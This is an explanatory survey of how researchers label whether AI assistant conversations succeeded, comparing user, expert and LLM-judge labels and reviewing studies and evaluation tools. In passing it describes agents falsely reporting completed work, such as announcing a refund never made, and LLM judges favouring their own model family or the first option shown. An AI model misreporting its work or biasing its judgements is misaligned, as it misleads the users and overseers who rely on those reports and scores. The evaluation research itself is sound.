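| Condition | Who can say that it applies | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 300 words | The user, after reading the form | A word counter |
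| Sounds like the user | The user | The user |
| Describes past jobs accurately | The user | The user, or someone with their CV |
| Addresses what the employer asked for | The user, by providing the advertisement | A recruiter |

The second row matters because an expert shouldn't overrule the user on taste. A recruiter might find the letter too informal, but if the user wanted it that way, the letter meets that condition. The roles are reversed for the password requirement. The programmer can say exactly what they need to know, but a security expert has to open the file to see that it only resets passwords.

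To collect such labels, researchers could ask users, soon after randomly chosen conversations, "What did you need, and what did it have to satisfy?" An open question avoids the trouble that searchers in Lewandowski and colleagues' study had with ready-made categories. The checker then receives the user's answer and the final result, but not the user's rating or thanks, which might sway the verdict. Satisfaction is worth recording as a separate label.

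Checkers need a way to decline to give a verdict. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked whether rewritten answers to difficult questions had fixed a known error, annotators marked 16 of 110 cases as outside their knowledge. Forced verdicts on those cases would have been no better informed than the programmers' ratings. Expert time is also expensive, so most teams could afford to split the label only for a sample.

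The user's list of conditions may still be incomplete. Someone who hasn't read the application form can't report its word limit. A recruiter checking the letter, who knows that such forms often have limits, could ask the user about one before giving a verdict. If the user then looks and finds a limit, it belongs on the list, because the user always needed a letter that the form would accept. The checker's own preferences don't belong there unless the user adopts them, and a user who learns of a flaw afterwards may too readily agree that it mattered. If researchers record which conditions the user gave unprompted and which came only after a checker's question, readers can calculate the success rate with and without the additions.

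## Having a language model infer the goal and label success

When neither the user nor an expert is available to label a conversation, teams often give the transcript to a large language model. The model must infer what the user wanted and judge whether the user got it.

### One question or several steps

The simplest method is to give a language model the transcript and ask whether the user succeeded. This costs little because it takes only one call. But the model has to assume some goal in order to answer, and a bare "yes" doesn't reveal which one.

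A longer procedure has the model write the goal down, much as a careful annotator would:

1. Pass in the whole transcript, along with the final result and a record of any tools the assistant used.
2. Ask for candidate goals, and for the user turns that support each one. Mark any goal without a supporting turn as inferred.
3. Turn each goal into conditions that someone could check separately. "A good hotel" is too vague, but "in the centre" and "under £100" will do.
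4. Judge each condition as met, not met or "cannot tell", and cite the evidence. Use a program for anything it can count or look up.
5. Combine the verdicts by a fixed rule.

One reasonable rule is to label a goal as failed if any condition is not met, successful if all are met, and "cannot tell" otherwise. Applying the rule first to the stated conditions alone, then to the stated and inferred conditions together, shows how much the success rate depends on the model's guesses.

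This rule wrongly fails more successful conversations as the list of conditions grows. If a conversation met all five of its conditions, and the model correctly labels each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, the conversation passes only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. A single prompt doesn't multiply errors in this way, although the model may miss a condition altogether.

Some evaluators give partial credit. DeepEval, a popular evaluation package, has a model list the user's intentions and then reports the fraction completed, as Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025) describe in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*. If a user wanted a hotel and train times but got only the hotel, the conversation would score one half. By contrast, the models that labelled AIDA's conversations for Piskala and colleagues judged each turn, and a goal counted as failed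 if any turn was bad.

The main advantage of the longer procedure is that a person can read the record and find the step that went wrong. It doesn't guarantee a better label, because even with the right conditions for success, a model can still accept a false report that the assistant met them, as Advani's judges tended to do.

### The cover letter with a model as scorer

Given the cover-letter transcript, a single prompt would almost certainly produce a "yes", because the user asked for a shorter letter, got one and said thanks. The longer procedure might produce this record:

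| Condition | Support | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter than the original | The opening request | Met |
| Includes the changes the user asked for | The revision requests | Met |
| Still suits the same job | Inferred from the letter | Met |
| Fits any length limit | Inferred, since people often shorten text to fit one | Cannot tell |

The conversation is a success by its stated conditions, but the label becomes "cannot tell" when the inferred conditions count too. This is more informative than "yes", but it still misses the failure. The 300-word limit is nowhere in the transcript, so even a much better model couldn't extract it. If the model guessed a limit, the verdict would depend on the guess, since the 320-word letter would fail a limit of 250 words and pass one of 350.

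The drawback of allowing "cannot tell" is that a model may overuse it. Almost any request could have a condition the user didn't mention, and a model that allows for an unstated length limit in every request for shorter text will rarely reach a verdict. It may be better to record such a condition as a question for the user and count it only if the user confirms it.

Information from outside the transcript can help a model infer goals that rereading the transcript wouldn't reveal. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) gave a model interviews with staff at a cybersecurity company and a list of the company's software tools, and asked it to infer needs the staff hadn't stated. One interview covered how team leads assess their analysts, partly by spending two hours per analyst each month listening to recorded calls.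 The model proposed using one of the company's existing tools to transcribe and screen the calls.

On average, two experts at the company rated 75% of the inferred needs as useful. But a useful suggestion isn't necessarily something the user wanted, and a scorer who treated every useful suggestion as an unstated goal would mark conversations as failures over things the user never cared about. For the cover letter, the model is missing the application form. If it had the form, it could read the limit instead of inferring it.

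### An evaluator in use

Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, includes an evaluator with two modes. In the basic mode, according to the documentation page *Goal success rate evaluator*, a language model reads the whole session, including the tools available to the agent and how the agent used them. The model infers the user's goals and answers "Yes" only if the agent achieved all of them. It also writes out its reasoning, which may show a reader which goals it inferred.

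The score is always 1 or 0, with no "cannot tell" option, so the model would have to pass or fail the cover letter. In one of the documentation's examples, a user asks to book a flight, and the agent lists some flights and asks whether to book one. The correct label is "No" because the agent hasn't booked a flight yet. Strands Agents also provides an evaluator that scores the fraction of the goal achieved, for teams that want to give credit for partial progress.

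In the other mode, which Strands Agents (2026) added in April, a person writes assertions about what the agent should do, and the model judges the session against those instead of inferring the goal. A user of the toolkit, dbermuehler, explained why this might be necessary in a feature request titled *Optional Case specific Goal for GoalSuccessRateEvaluator*. In the request's example, a user types only an issue number. The agent asks whether to rerun the validation for that issue, the user says yes, and the agent starts it. The evaluator marked this as a failure, although it was the right way to handle an unclear request. According to dbermuehler, this happened because the opening message hadn't made the goal obvious.

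When assertions are supplied, the verdict depends on how they are worded. The documentation gives three for a user who needs to book a flight to Paris next Friday: the agent confirmed the destination, confirmed the date, and "provided a booking confirmation or next steps". All three describe the agent's behaviour rather than the user's goal, which was to have a flight. An agent that confirmed Paris and Friday, listed some flights and offered to book one would arguably satisfy them, since an offer to book is a next step. By the logic of the Los Angeles example, the same session should fail in the basic mode.

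AWS offers a similar choice in a managed service. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) lists both assertions for a session's goals and evaluators that developers write as ordinary code. Code would suit the cover letter because a program can count to 300 more reliably than a language model, but someone would still have to specify the limit.

Assertions work well for tests that a team writes in advance, where they serve the same purpose as an assigned goal. Ordinary chat logs don't include them. Someone could read each conversation and write assertions for it, but that person would be doing the inference the team hoped to automate.

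### How well models recover goals

Models are fairly good at finding goals that people state, though they tend to list too many. Sivakumar and colleagues also had their model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, extract the needs that staff had stated outright in twelve interviews of about an hour each. In the best run, it listed 22 needs, including all the real ones, but only 73% of the list was correct. The published percentages imply that there were 16 real needs and that the model added six others.

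The result depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies. At the highest temperature, the model listed 37 needs, of which 41% were correct. Sivakumar and colleagues identified the best of four settings using scores on these same interviews, so precision on new interviews could well be lower than 73%.

Users can also say whether a model has understood them. In *OnGoal*, Coscia, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a chat window that tracks the user's goals during the conversation. After each message, GPT-4o infers any new goals and merges them with the existing list by combining, replacing or keeping items. It then marks whether the assistant's reply confirms, contradicts or ignores each goal, and quotes phrases from the reply as evidence.

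Twenty people used either the full system or a plainer version to write an article, then rated the accuracy of each stage from 1 to 5. Coscia and colleagues didn't count how often users accepted or rejected an inferred goal, so these ratings are the closest substitute for an acceptance rate.

| Stage | Average rating | Who rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring goals | 3.6 | 10 users of the plainer version |
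| Inferring goals | 4.1 | 10 users of the full system |
| Merging goals | 4.0 | 10 users of the full system |
| Judging replies against goals | 2.9 | 10 users of the full system |

Users trusted the model more to infer their goals than to judge whether those goals were met. One said the model sometimes counted the same kind of evidence as satisfying a goal and sometimes as ignoring it. Another was confused when the model marked a goal as ignored even though the part that mattered to them was there.

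The ratings for inference mostly concern stated goals, because *OnGoal* defines a goal as a question, request, offer or suggestion in the user's messages, such as "Why did you include a dog in the story?" The experiment also supplied the six main goals, such as using formal language, so the model didn't have to infer them.

Showing users the model's verdict can change theirs. One participant first judged a goal unmet, then read the system's evidence and decided it was met. The evidence may have shown the participant something they had missed, or led them to accept a lower standard. Researchers testing a model's labels against users' labels should therefore collect the users' labels first.

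### Recovering conditions that nobody stated

Hidden conditions are harder to study because researchers need to know what they were. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) solves this by generating 500 planning puzzles instead of using chats. The puzzles cover five domains, such as stacking blocks or directing planetary rovers. In each puzzle, a human has a goal with two to six conditions, but the robot's instructions omit at least one of them. The human also has some false beliefs about the starting situation.

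The language model receives the robot's incomplete goal, the rules of the domain, both versions of the starting situation, and the plan the human expects the robot to follow. It has to name every condition in the human's goal. For example, if the robot's incomplete goal is only to have block 5 on block 1, but the human's plan also puts block 3 on block 4, that second placement may be part of the human's goal or just a step towards it.

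Many runs with two of the four models didn't finish. The table gives the best and worst results from the more successful of two prompts, among the model and domain combinations that Sikes and Sreedharan chose for comparison.

| Model and domain | All conditions found | Hidden conditions found | Complete goal exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, rovers | 88% | 75% | 52% |
| Gemma-4-26B, satellites | 47% | 30% | 4% |

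Sikes and Sreedharan warn that the figures for all conditions make the models look better than they are, because they include conditions already in the robot's instructions. The satellite puzzles had about five conditions on average, and the robot already had two of them. A model that only repeated those two would find about 40%, not far below Gemma's 47%. The column for hidden conditions is a better measure of inference.

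The last column matters most for labelling success, because one missing or invented condition can reverse the verdict. In its best result, Qwen found three quarters of the hidden conditions but still got nearly half of the complete goals wrong.

In some domains, the models often invented conditions. Qwen added at least one to 5% of its answers about rovers and 25% of its answers about blocks. A third model, Mistral-Small-24B, added about four to 82% of its answers about blocks. A scorer using such a list would mark conversations as failures for not meeting conditions that no user had.

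In a second experiment, the models could first question another language model that knew the human's complete goal. The share of goals Gemma got exactly right in the blocks domain rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen's share in the rovers domain fell from 52% to 37%. The other model's replies often listed the hidden conditions outright, though some contained mistakes. Even so, the share of Qwen's answers with invented conditions rose from 11% to 36% across the five domains. More information about a goal evidently gave Qwen more material for inventing conditions.

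These percentages won't carry over to chats. The models were small by current standards, and a stronger one would probably do better. The puzzles also included the human's whole plan, which a chat user rarely gives. But Sikes and Sreedharan altered the goals at random, so the models couldn't use knowledge of what people usually want. A model reading a chat can guess that someone who asks for a hotel near a hospital may be visiting a patient. Such guesses recover some of the user's real conditions but also add false ones.

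### Learned rubrics and likely endings

Other methods don't ask a model directly whether the user succeeded. An earlier one, SPUR, learns signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction from labelled examples. In *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024) used conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in which users had clicked "like" or "dislike". GPT-4 listed up to three ways each user had shown satisfaction or dissatisfaction, then condensed the lists into a rubric with ten signs of each.

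To score a new conversation, GPT-4 gives every sign 0 if it is absent, or 1 to 10 according to how much it probably affected the user. With sᵢ for the signs of satisfaction and dⱼ for the signs of dissatisfaction, the total is

R = Σ sᵢ − Σ dⱼ

SPUR predicted 78.4% of the Bing Copilot labels correctly, compared with 76.6% for GPT-4 without a learned rubric. Always giving the more common label would apparently have scored 69.5%, based on published figures for two other methods that are consistent with their having done so. The rubric helped more on MultiWOZ, where it raised accuracy from 57.3% to 64.4%, although the labels there came from outside annotators.

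SPUR predicts satisfaction, so some of its signs would be misleading as measures of success. Gratitude is one of the ten signs of satisfaction for Bing Copilot, so the cover-letter user's "thanks" would raise the score. Rubrics also differ between systems. Those learned from MultiWOZ include signs specific to a booking service, such as a confirmed booking, and Lin and colleagues found that the Bing Copilot rubric worked less well on MultiWOZ. A team could apply the same method to success if it already had conversations with known outcomes.

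Soroka and colleagues tried to avoid using either a judge or labelled examples. To identify goals, they have a language model summarise what each user wanted, and software groups summaries with similar meanings. They set the software to make too many groups, and the model names them and selects which to merge. The method therefore still relies on a model's interpretation of the goal, but not on its judgement of success. The groups show what kinds of help people seek, but they are too broad for judging success, as an annotator's categories are.

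To detect success, Soroka and colleagues test whether a conversation looks finished. They add a special marker to the end of each training conversation and train a small language model to predict the assistant's last reply followed by the marker. They then give the model a new conversation without the marker. If the model predicts the marker next, they count the conversation as complete. If it predicts another request or reply, something is probably missing, and the predicted text may suggest what is missing.

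This method assumes that each conversation has one goal and that most users achieve theirs. Soroka and colleagues justify the second assumption by arguing that people would notice frequent failures even without a special tool. But a team that doesn't know its success rate can't be sure the assumption holds. If half the users gave up, the model would learn to treat giving up as a normal ending.

The table compares the small model (8 billion parameters) with a 70-billion-parameter judge from the same family. Soroka and colleagues trained the small model separately for each kind of conversation except general chat.

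| Conversations | Small model's accuracy | Larger judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 74% | 43% |
| Programming help | 47% | 53% |
| Insurance | 91% | 95% |
| Online shopping | 92% | 92% |
| Databases, terminals and knowledge bases | 98% | 97% |

The lead on general chat is less impressive than it looks. Soroka and colleagues labelled 100 of these conversations by hand, and the published precision and recall imply that about 69 were complete, so labelling every conversation complete would have been right about 69% of the time. Programming help was difficult to judge because users often got their answer in the first reply and then asked follow-up questions, so the conversation had no natural end.

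In the other four rows, the researchers created the incomplete conversations by cutting off complete ones at a random turn. High accuracy there shows that the model can notice a missing ending, but not that it can notice a wrong answer in a conversation that ends normally, such as one where the agent announces a refund it never made. The cover-letter conversation also ends normally, so it would almost certainly count as complete.

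### Testing for four common errors

A team can look for predictable errors by changing a transcript in a way that should have a known effect on the label.

| Error | Test | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the goal off the answer | Keep the request but swap in a different reply | The inferred goal changes to fit the reply |
| Trusting a polite ending | Add thanks to conversations known to have failed | More of them count as successes |
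| Adding goals | Use conversations whose full goal is known | The model lists conditions that aren't in the goal |
| Taking the first request as the whole goal | Insert a later condition that the result doesn't meet | The condition is missing from the list, or the verdict stays "success" |

A model's verdicts can vary from run to run, so the first step is to label the unchanged transcripts twice. If 4% of the verdicts differ between those two runs, a change in 5% of them after adding thanks to the transcripts is no evidence that politeness affects the verdicts.

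Inferring the user's goal from the assistant's answer is a hindsight error. One test for it is to replace the wedding toast with a seating plan and check whether the inferred goal changes. This is easier with a model than with annotators because the model can judge each version in a fresh call, while annotators would have to be split into two groups. The transcript should stop after the swapped reply, because the user's later messages responded to the original.

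For the politeness test, failed conversations should be identified by checking the outcome, such as whether the database contains a refund. A user's thanks can be evidence of success when the condition is a matter of taste, but not evidence that a refund went through. The assistant's statements should be tested the same way, because Advani's judges were much more likely to accept an agent's work when the agent announced completion.

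Counting the goals a model wrongly adds requires an answer key, which datasets with assigned goals provide. Suppose 100 conversations have 400 conditions between them, and the model lists 450, of which 380 are correct. It has found 95% of the real conditions, but 16% of its list is invented. Invented conditions that the assistant didn't meet lower the measured success rate. If 80% of conversations succeeded and the model wrongly marked a tenth of those as failures for this reason, the measured rate would be 72%.

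A model that takes the first request as the whole goal usually makes the opposite mistake, because it passes conversations that failed a later condition. To test for this, someone could insert "it also needs parking" before the final booking in a hotel conversation and change nothing else. If the hotel has no parking, the label should change to failure. The same error can also lower the success rate, as it could in the issue-number conversation, where the user's goal became clear only in the second message.

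## What changes when language models replace annotators

Before a team lets an LLM judge label conversations alone, it usually compares some of the model's labels with annotators' labels. Good agreement suggests the model can do the annotators' job. But a success rate is supposed to reflect whether users got what they wanted, and annotators often misjudge that, so the team also needs to compare the model's labels with the users' own.

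A language model's rate of agreement with annotators doesn't determine how often it agrees with users. Suppose annotators' success-or-failure labels match the users' own on 65 of 100 conversations, and a model's labels match the annotators' on 85. If the annotators were wrong about all 15 conversations where the model disagrees with them, the model matches the users on 80. If the annotators were right about all 15, the model matches the users on only 50. A model that agreed with the annotators on all 100 would match the users on 65.

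### Speakers' reports on 1,636 conversations

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová et al., 2026) compared LLM judges with participants on one set of conversations and with outside raters on another. The first set, CANDOR, contains recorded conversations between strangers who had agreed to talk for at least 25 minutes. Afterwards the speakers answered a long survey about how much they had enjoyed the conversation and how well it had gone. Züfle and colleagues turned the answers into a score from 0 to 1, which they could calculate for 1,636 of the 1,656 conversations. The speakers had no task, so the score is closer to a measure of satisfaction than of success.

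Four open models rated each conversation from 0 to 10. Three could work from the audio or the transcript, and the fourth read only transcripts. Züfle and colleagues tried several prompts and reported the best one for each model. Even so, the highest rank correlation with the speakers' scores was 0.32, from Phi-4-Multimodal using the audio. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked the conversations in the same order as the speakers, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

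The judges could tell very good conversations from very bad ones. When Züfle and colleagues paired each of the 91 highest-scoring conversations with each of the 35 lowest, Phi-4's ratings put 93.6% of the pairs in the right order. But always choosing the longer transcript got 83.2% right, perhaps because strangers who get on well talk for longer. The other 1,510 conversations fell in between. On 1,000 less extreme pairs, the best judge was right 66.4% of the time and the length rule 61.3%. A team labelling its own logs would probably face many more ordinary cases than extreme ones.

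Showing a judge both conversations and asking which was better didn't help. Phi-4 and one other model chose whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time. Phi-4 scored 50.0% in the test of extremes, where each pair appeared in both orders, so a judge that always chose the first would be right exactly half the time.

### Two hundred calls about flights

Züfle and colleagues released 200 voice calls in which a person either booked a flight for two or rescheduled one passenger. Callers attempted each of 40 tasks five times, once with each of four commercial voice assistants and once with a human agent. Outside raters, about four per task, compared the calls in pairs and judged which agent had handled the task better and which sounded more human. The raters' majority vote was the reference, so this test measures whether automated judges agree with outsiders, not with the callers.

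| Method | Right about the task | Right about sounding human |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, compared with the others | 84.2% | 86.7% |
| Always choosing the shorter call | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, transcript | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, transcript | 52.2% | 54.2% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, audio | 49.5% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, audio | 38.4% | 37.9% |

No judge beat the shorter-call rule on the task, though Phi-4 beat it on how human the agent sounded. The rule makes sense for bookings, because an agent that mishears a date needs extra turns to correct it. Longer conversations between the strangers tended to be better, so a judge that treated length as a general sign of quality would often choose the wrong call. Always choosing the longer call would score 35% on the task, close to Qwen3-Omni's 38.4%, but the results don't show that length explains Qwen3-Omni's score.

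The 64.7% figure is an average over transcripts from two speech-recognition programs. The published range implies that the same judge scored about 56% with one program's transcripts and 73% with the other's. With the better transcripts, the judge beat the shorter-call rule, but nobody could have known beforehand which program to use. Teams that score spoken conversations should check how much their labels depend on the transcription.

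Züfle and colleagues tested only small models, with at most about 30 billion parameters. A frontier model would probably follow a booking call better, so these results don't set a limit on what LLM judges can do. They do show why a judge should be compared with a simple rule, since 64.7% might have seemed like moderate success without the rule's 65.0% as a baseline.

### Putting judges on one scale

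Judges also use their scales differently, so a 7 from one may mean the same as a 5 from another. To make the scores comparable, Züfle and colleagues selected 32 CANDOR conversations as a fixed reference set. A new judge scores these 32, and a formula then shifts and stretches all its scores so that their average and spread on the set match the speakers':

calibrated score = μₕ + (σₕ / σₘ) · (c − μₘ)

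Here c is the judge's raw score, μₘ and σₘ are the mean and standard deviation of the judge's scores on the 32 conversations, and μₕ and σₕ are the mean and standard deviation of the speakers' scores on the same conversations, 0.785 and 0.094. If a judge's scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, a raw 7 becomes 0.785 + 0.094 × (7 − 5) / 2, or 0.879, and a raw 3 becomes 0.691.

Züfle and colleagues fitted the calibration only to conversations between strangers, but it also brought the judges' scores closer together on the flight calls. They measured the distance between two judges as the average amount one judge's scores would have to move to match the distribution of the other's. For overall success, this distance fell from 1.44 to 0.29.

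Calibrating a judge's scores to the right average and spread can't improve its ranking of conversations, because the scores stay in the same order. Phi-4's correlation, for example, stays at 0.32. Random scores can be calibrated to the same average and spread, so similar-looking scores from several calibrated judges are not evidence that any of them found the failures.

The calibrated score can also mislead readers about a single conversation. If a judge's linear correlation with the speakers is 0.32, a conversation one standard deviation above the judge's average will, on average, be only 0.32 standard deviations above the speakers' average. The best estimate for the raw 7 is then about 0.815, not 0.879. Matching the spread makes scores comparable between judges, but it makes a weak judge's high and low scores more extreme than its accuracy justifies.

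### Judging on behalf of one user

Users with different needs can disagree about the same reply, whereas everyone who called about a flight wanted much the same thing. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant that tries to account for these differences. It infers a profile of the user from papers they choose, suggests ways to tailor a report to them, and then writes the report. The assistant did well in tests with simulated users and LLM judges. Balepur and colleagues then watched 21 computer science researchers use it in 90-minute interviews. The participants made 1,044 judgements about profiles, suggestions and reports, and were satisfied in 73% of them.

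The other 27% revealed nine common problems that the automatic tests had missed. For example, profiles overstated what a user knew, and suggestions were too narrow or drifted from the question. Some complaints would be hard for any outsider to predict, such as that a statement in the profile was accurate but unimportant.

Balepur and colleagues next tested whether LLM judges could find these problems when told what to look for. They matched each output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, one of them chosen for its similar style. Each of the four judges saw a definition of the problem, six worked examples and the same context as the user. Always answering "liked" would be right two thirds of the time, and no judge did significantly better than that.

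Accuracy is a harsh measure here, because a judge can be useful even if it is no more accurate than always giving the more common answer. Suppose users disliked 30 of 90 outputs. Always answering "liked" gets 60 right but finds no problems. A judge that flags 30 outputs, 15 of them correctly, also gets 60 right, but half its flags are correct, compared with the third expected from flagging at random. The judges in the study may therefore have picked up some of what users wanted, but the results show that a team couldn't have relied on them to replace the interviews, at least for judging single outputs from this assistant.

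One remedy is to give the judge more information about the user. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese conversations in which 90 people planned meals, gifts, trips or studies and rated each reply from 1 to 5. Before judging someone's travel conversation, a model read that person's rated conversations on the other subjects. It noted how strictly they scored, what raised a reply from 3 to 4 or from 4 to 5, and what format they preferred. The method then adjusted the new scores to fit the distribution of the person's past ratings.

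| Method | Correlation with the user's rating | F1 for finding dissatisfied replies |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from a judge without the user's history | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Reusing the user's past scores | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Judge with the user's history | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Much of the gain in correlation seems to come from knowing how strict each user is, since reusing old scores did almost as well. But the judge given a history was clearly better at finding the replies that disappointed users, which matters more to someone looking for failures.

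Unlike the calibration on 32 conversations, adjusting the scores for each user can improve the correlation. Lowering every score for a strict user moves that user's conversations below an easy-going user's, but doesn't change the order of the strict user's own conversations.

These results come from Qwen3-8B, a small model. Using the same method on a subset of 20 users, GPT-5.4-mini reached a correlation of 0.42 with users' ratings, which still accounts for only about 18% of their variation (0.42²). Wang and colleagues recommend the method for screening assistants before a study with users, not for replacing the study. The method also needs users who have rated earlier conversations, and past ratings can't reveal a condition that is new to this conversation, such as the limit on an application form.

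### What OpenAI's classifier reads

OpenAI already uses models to label conversations on a scale that annotators couldn't match. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used models to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Most of the classifiers identified topics and purposes, but one, Interaction Quality, estimated whether users were satisfied.

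For this label, GPT-5 receives the chosen message, the ten messages before it and the two after it, each cut to 5,000 characters. It looks for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message and answers "Good", "Bad" or "Unknown". If the chosen message were the cover-letter user's last request for a revision, the next two would be the 320-word draft and "thanks, that's fine", and the label would almost certainly be "Good". If the chosen message were the thank-you, GPT-5 would have no later reaction to assess.

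The classifier measures how users visibly react, a signal that Liu and colleagues found noisy. It labelled about three times as many interactions "Good" as "Bad" in late 2024, and more than four times as many by July 2025. Both ratios leave out interactions labelled "Unknown", and a pleased user may still have a wrong answer, so neither ratio is a success rate.

The rise could also partly reflect changes in what people asked for. The ratio was 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media, but more than 7 for a category that includes small talk and role play. Technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5% over the year to July 2025, which would have raised the overall ratio even if ChatGPT had not improved. Media requests grew from 2% to just over 7%, which would have lowered it. Comparing the ratio within each topic over time would separate these effects from real improvement.

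Chatterji and colleagues published the prompts for their other classifiers but not for this one. They validated it against human labels of WildChat conversations and examined how it correlated with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Requests for information or advice score higher than other messages in both the classifier's labels and users' direct feedback. This agreement is evidence that the classifier can compare large groups of messages, but not that it labels individual messages correctly.

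The comparison with human labels was bound to be weak because the annotators hardly agreed with each other. Thoughtful Technologist's commentary, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, reports a sample of 149 conversations and a kappa between annotators of 0.13 for interaction quality, compared with 0.46 for conversation topic. If 0.13 roughly measures one annotator's reliability, even a perfect classifier would correlate with that annotator at no more than about 0.36 (√0.13), so poor agreement with these annotators would not show that the classifier was bad.

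Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that, for labels of users' intentions, "we never directly observe the ground truth". They treat the labels as the best guesses a person would make. That standard is reasonable for describing how people use ChatGPT, but someone who needs a success rate must know how often those guesses are right.

### How pooled labels flatter a judge

Teams that validate a judge against annotators often combine several annotators' labels into one reference, such as a majority vote or a median. They then compare how closely the judge matches this reference with how closely the annotators match each other. This comparison favours the judge, because combining labels removes some of the annotators' individual mistakes.

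Suppose three annotators and a model each label 80% of conversations correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two annotators agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The majority of the three is right 89.6% of the time, so the model agrees with it 73.8% of the time. Comparing 73.8% with 68% makes the model seem almost six points better than the annotators, although they are equally accurate. The fair comparison is with a fourth annotator of the same quality, who would also agree with the majority 73.8% of the time.

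He, Shan and colleagues (2026) found this effect in published tests of LLM judges on software texts (*When Agreement Hides Disagreement*). In one test, six people had rated how well 400 commit messages (programmers' short notes on code changes) explained the reason for a change. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Messages | GPT-4 with the pooled label | Raters with one another | One rater with the other five's pooled label |
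|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The 200 with the most disagreement | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 is slightly behind the fairer standard in the last column on the whole set, and its lead on the disputed messages loses statistical significance. It appears better than people if the reader compares only the first two columns.

Looking only at disputed items can also make a judge look better than it is. If researchers pick items on which certain raters disagreed, those raters will have low agreement on them, but a judge who played no part in the selection isn't affected in this way. On the most disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43. He et al. then put a human rater in the judge's place and selected disputed summaries using the other two raters. The human also appeared to win, by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for the other.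 GPT-4-turbo led by less on the same summaries, by 0.26 and 0.30.

He and colleagues also tested newer frontier models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) but found no consistent improvement over the older judges. The new models agreed with the pooled labels less than GPT-4 did on how well commit messages explained the reason for a change (0.60 to 0.64, against 0.75). They agreed more than GPT-4 did on how well the messages described the change itself (0.45 to 0.54, against 0.41). The new models used the older studies' prompts, which may not have suited them. Software texts are also very different from conversations, so this is only indirect evidence about how well frontier models would label success.

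Two programmers can disagree about whether a code summary is concise enough without either being wrong. When annotators disagree about whether a user got a suitable hotel, a fact would usually settle the question, but only the user may know it. Their disagreement is a warning that the transcript leaves the answer open. For example, when Ma and colleagues' three annotators all gave different answers, they did no better than guessing. A team that replaces three annotators with one model loses this warning. Running the model three times only partly restores it, because the model may make the same guess each time about something the transcript doesn't reveal.

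### One mistake on every conversation

Annotators make many mistakes, but they don't all make the same ones. Suppose ten annotators each label 1,000 conversations, and one of them counts every polite ending as a success. If a fifth of the conversations are failures that end politely, this annotator wrongly passes 200 of them, which raises the overall success rate by two points. If a model that makes the same mistake labels all 10,000 conversations, it wrongly passes 2,000 and raises the rate by 20 points. Labelling a million conversations would make the measured rate more precise but leave it 20 points too high.

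Annotators can share errors too, as Verberne's search assessors seem to have done. Replacing them with a model makes a shared error harder to notice, because no other annotator is there to label the same conversations differently. Using several models can restore some of that disagreement, but only where they make different mistakes.

A judge's errors can also affect one assistant more than another. Wang and colleagues used their Qwen3-8B judge to compare assistants on 300 replies, without collecting new user ratings. It ranked Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge had been validated against ratings from users who never saw these assistants' replies. If it rates one assistant's style more highly than users do, that assistant moves up the ranking, and nothing in the benchmark would reveal the error.

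A known form of this problem is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output or that of closely related models. It can't explain the poor results on the flight calls, because the judges there were Qwen and Phi models and the assistants came from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Inworld. It could affect GPT-5's labels for ChatGPT conversations. The instruction to look for the user's reaction should limit it, but GPT-5 also receives ChatGPT's replies. A team can test for self-preference by collecting conversations with known outcomes from several assistants and having judges from different model families label them. If each judge wrongly passes more of its own family's failed conversations than the other judges do, the comparison between assistants isn't reliable.

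Researchers test LLM judges less often than they should. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from a leading 2025 language-technology conference and found that 17 used LLM judges to score simulated users' conversations. Ten of those 17 checked whether the judge was reliable. Only two of the 31 ran studies with real end users.

### The case for replacement

Despite these problems, a model may still be the better choice, most obviously because it costs less. At one minute each, a person would need more than 18,000 hours to read 1.1 million conversations, or about nine years of full-time work. Having three annotators read each conversation would take about 27 years of work in total. The long procedure, in which a model lists conditions and checks each one, costs more than asking a single question but far less than paying annotators.

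A large sample also covers uses that a small one would miss. Computer programming accounts for 4.2% of the messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified. If annotators labelled 300 random conversations, only about 13 would be about programming, too few to tell whether ChatGPT was improving at it. A model can label thousands of conversations. The errors that recur across its labels may matter less when a team compares the same topic from month to month, as long as the model, the prompt and the kinds of conversation stay the same.

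Consistency is a more limited advantage. A model doesn't get tired, and it applies one set of instructions to every conversation, whereas annotators differ in how strict they are. But Phi-4 consistently picked whichever conversation came first, which made its comparisons worthless. Switching models can also change every label at once, so a team that does this should have the new model relabel some old conversations before interpreting a change in the success rate.

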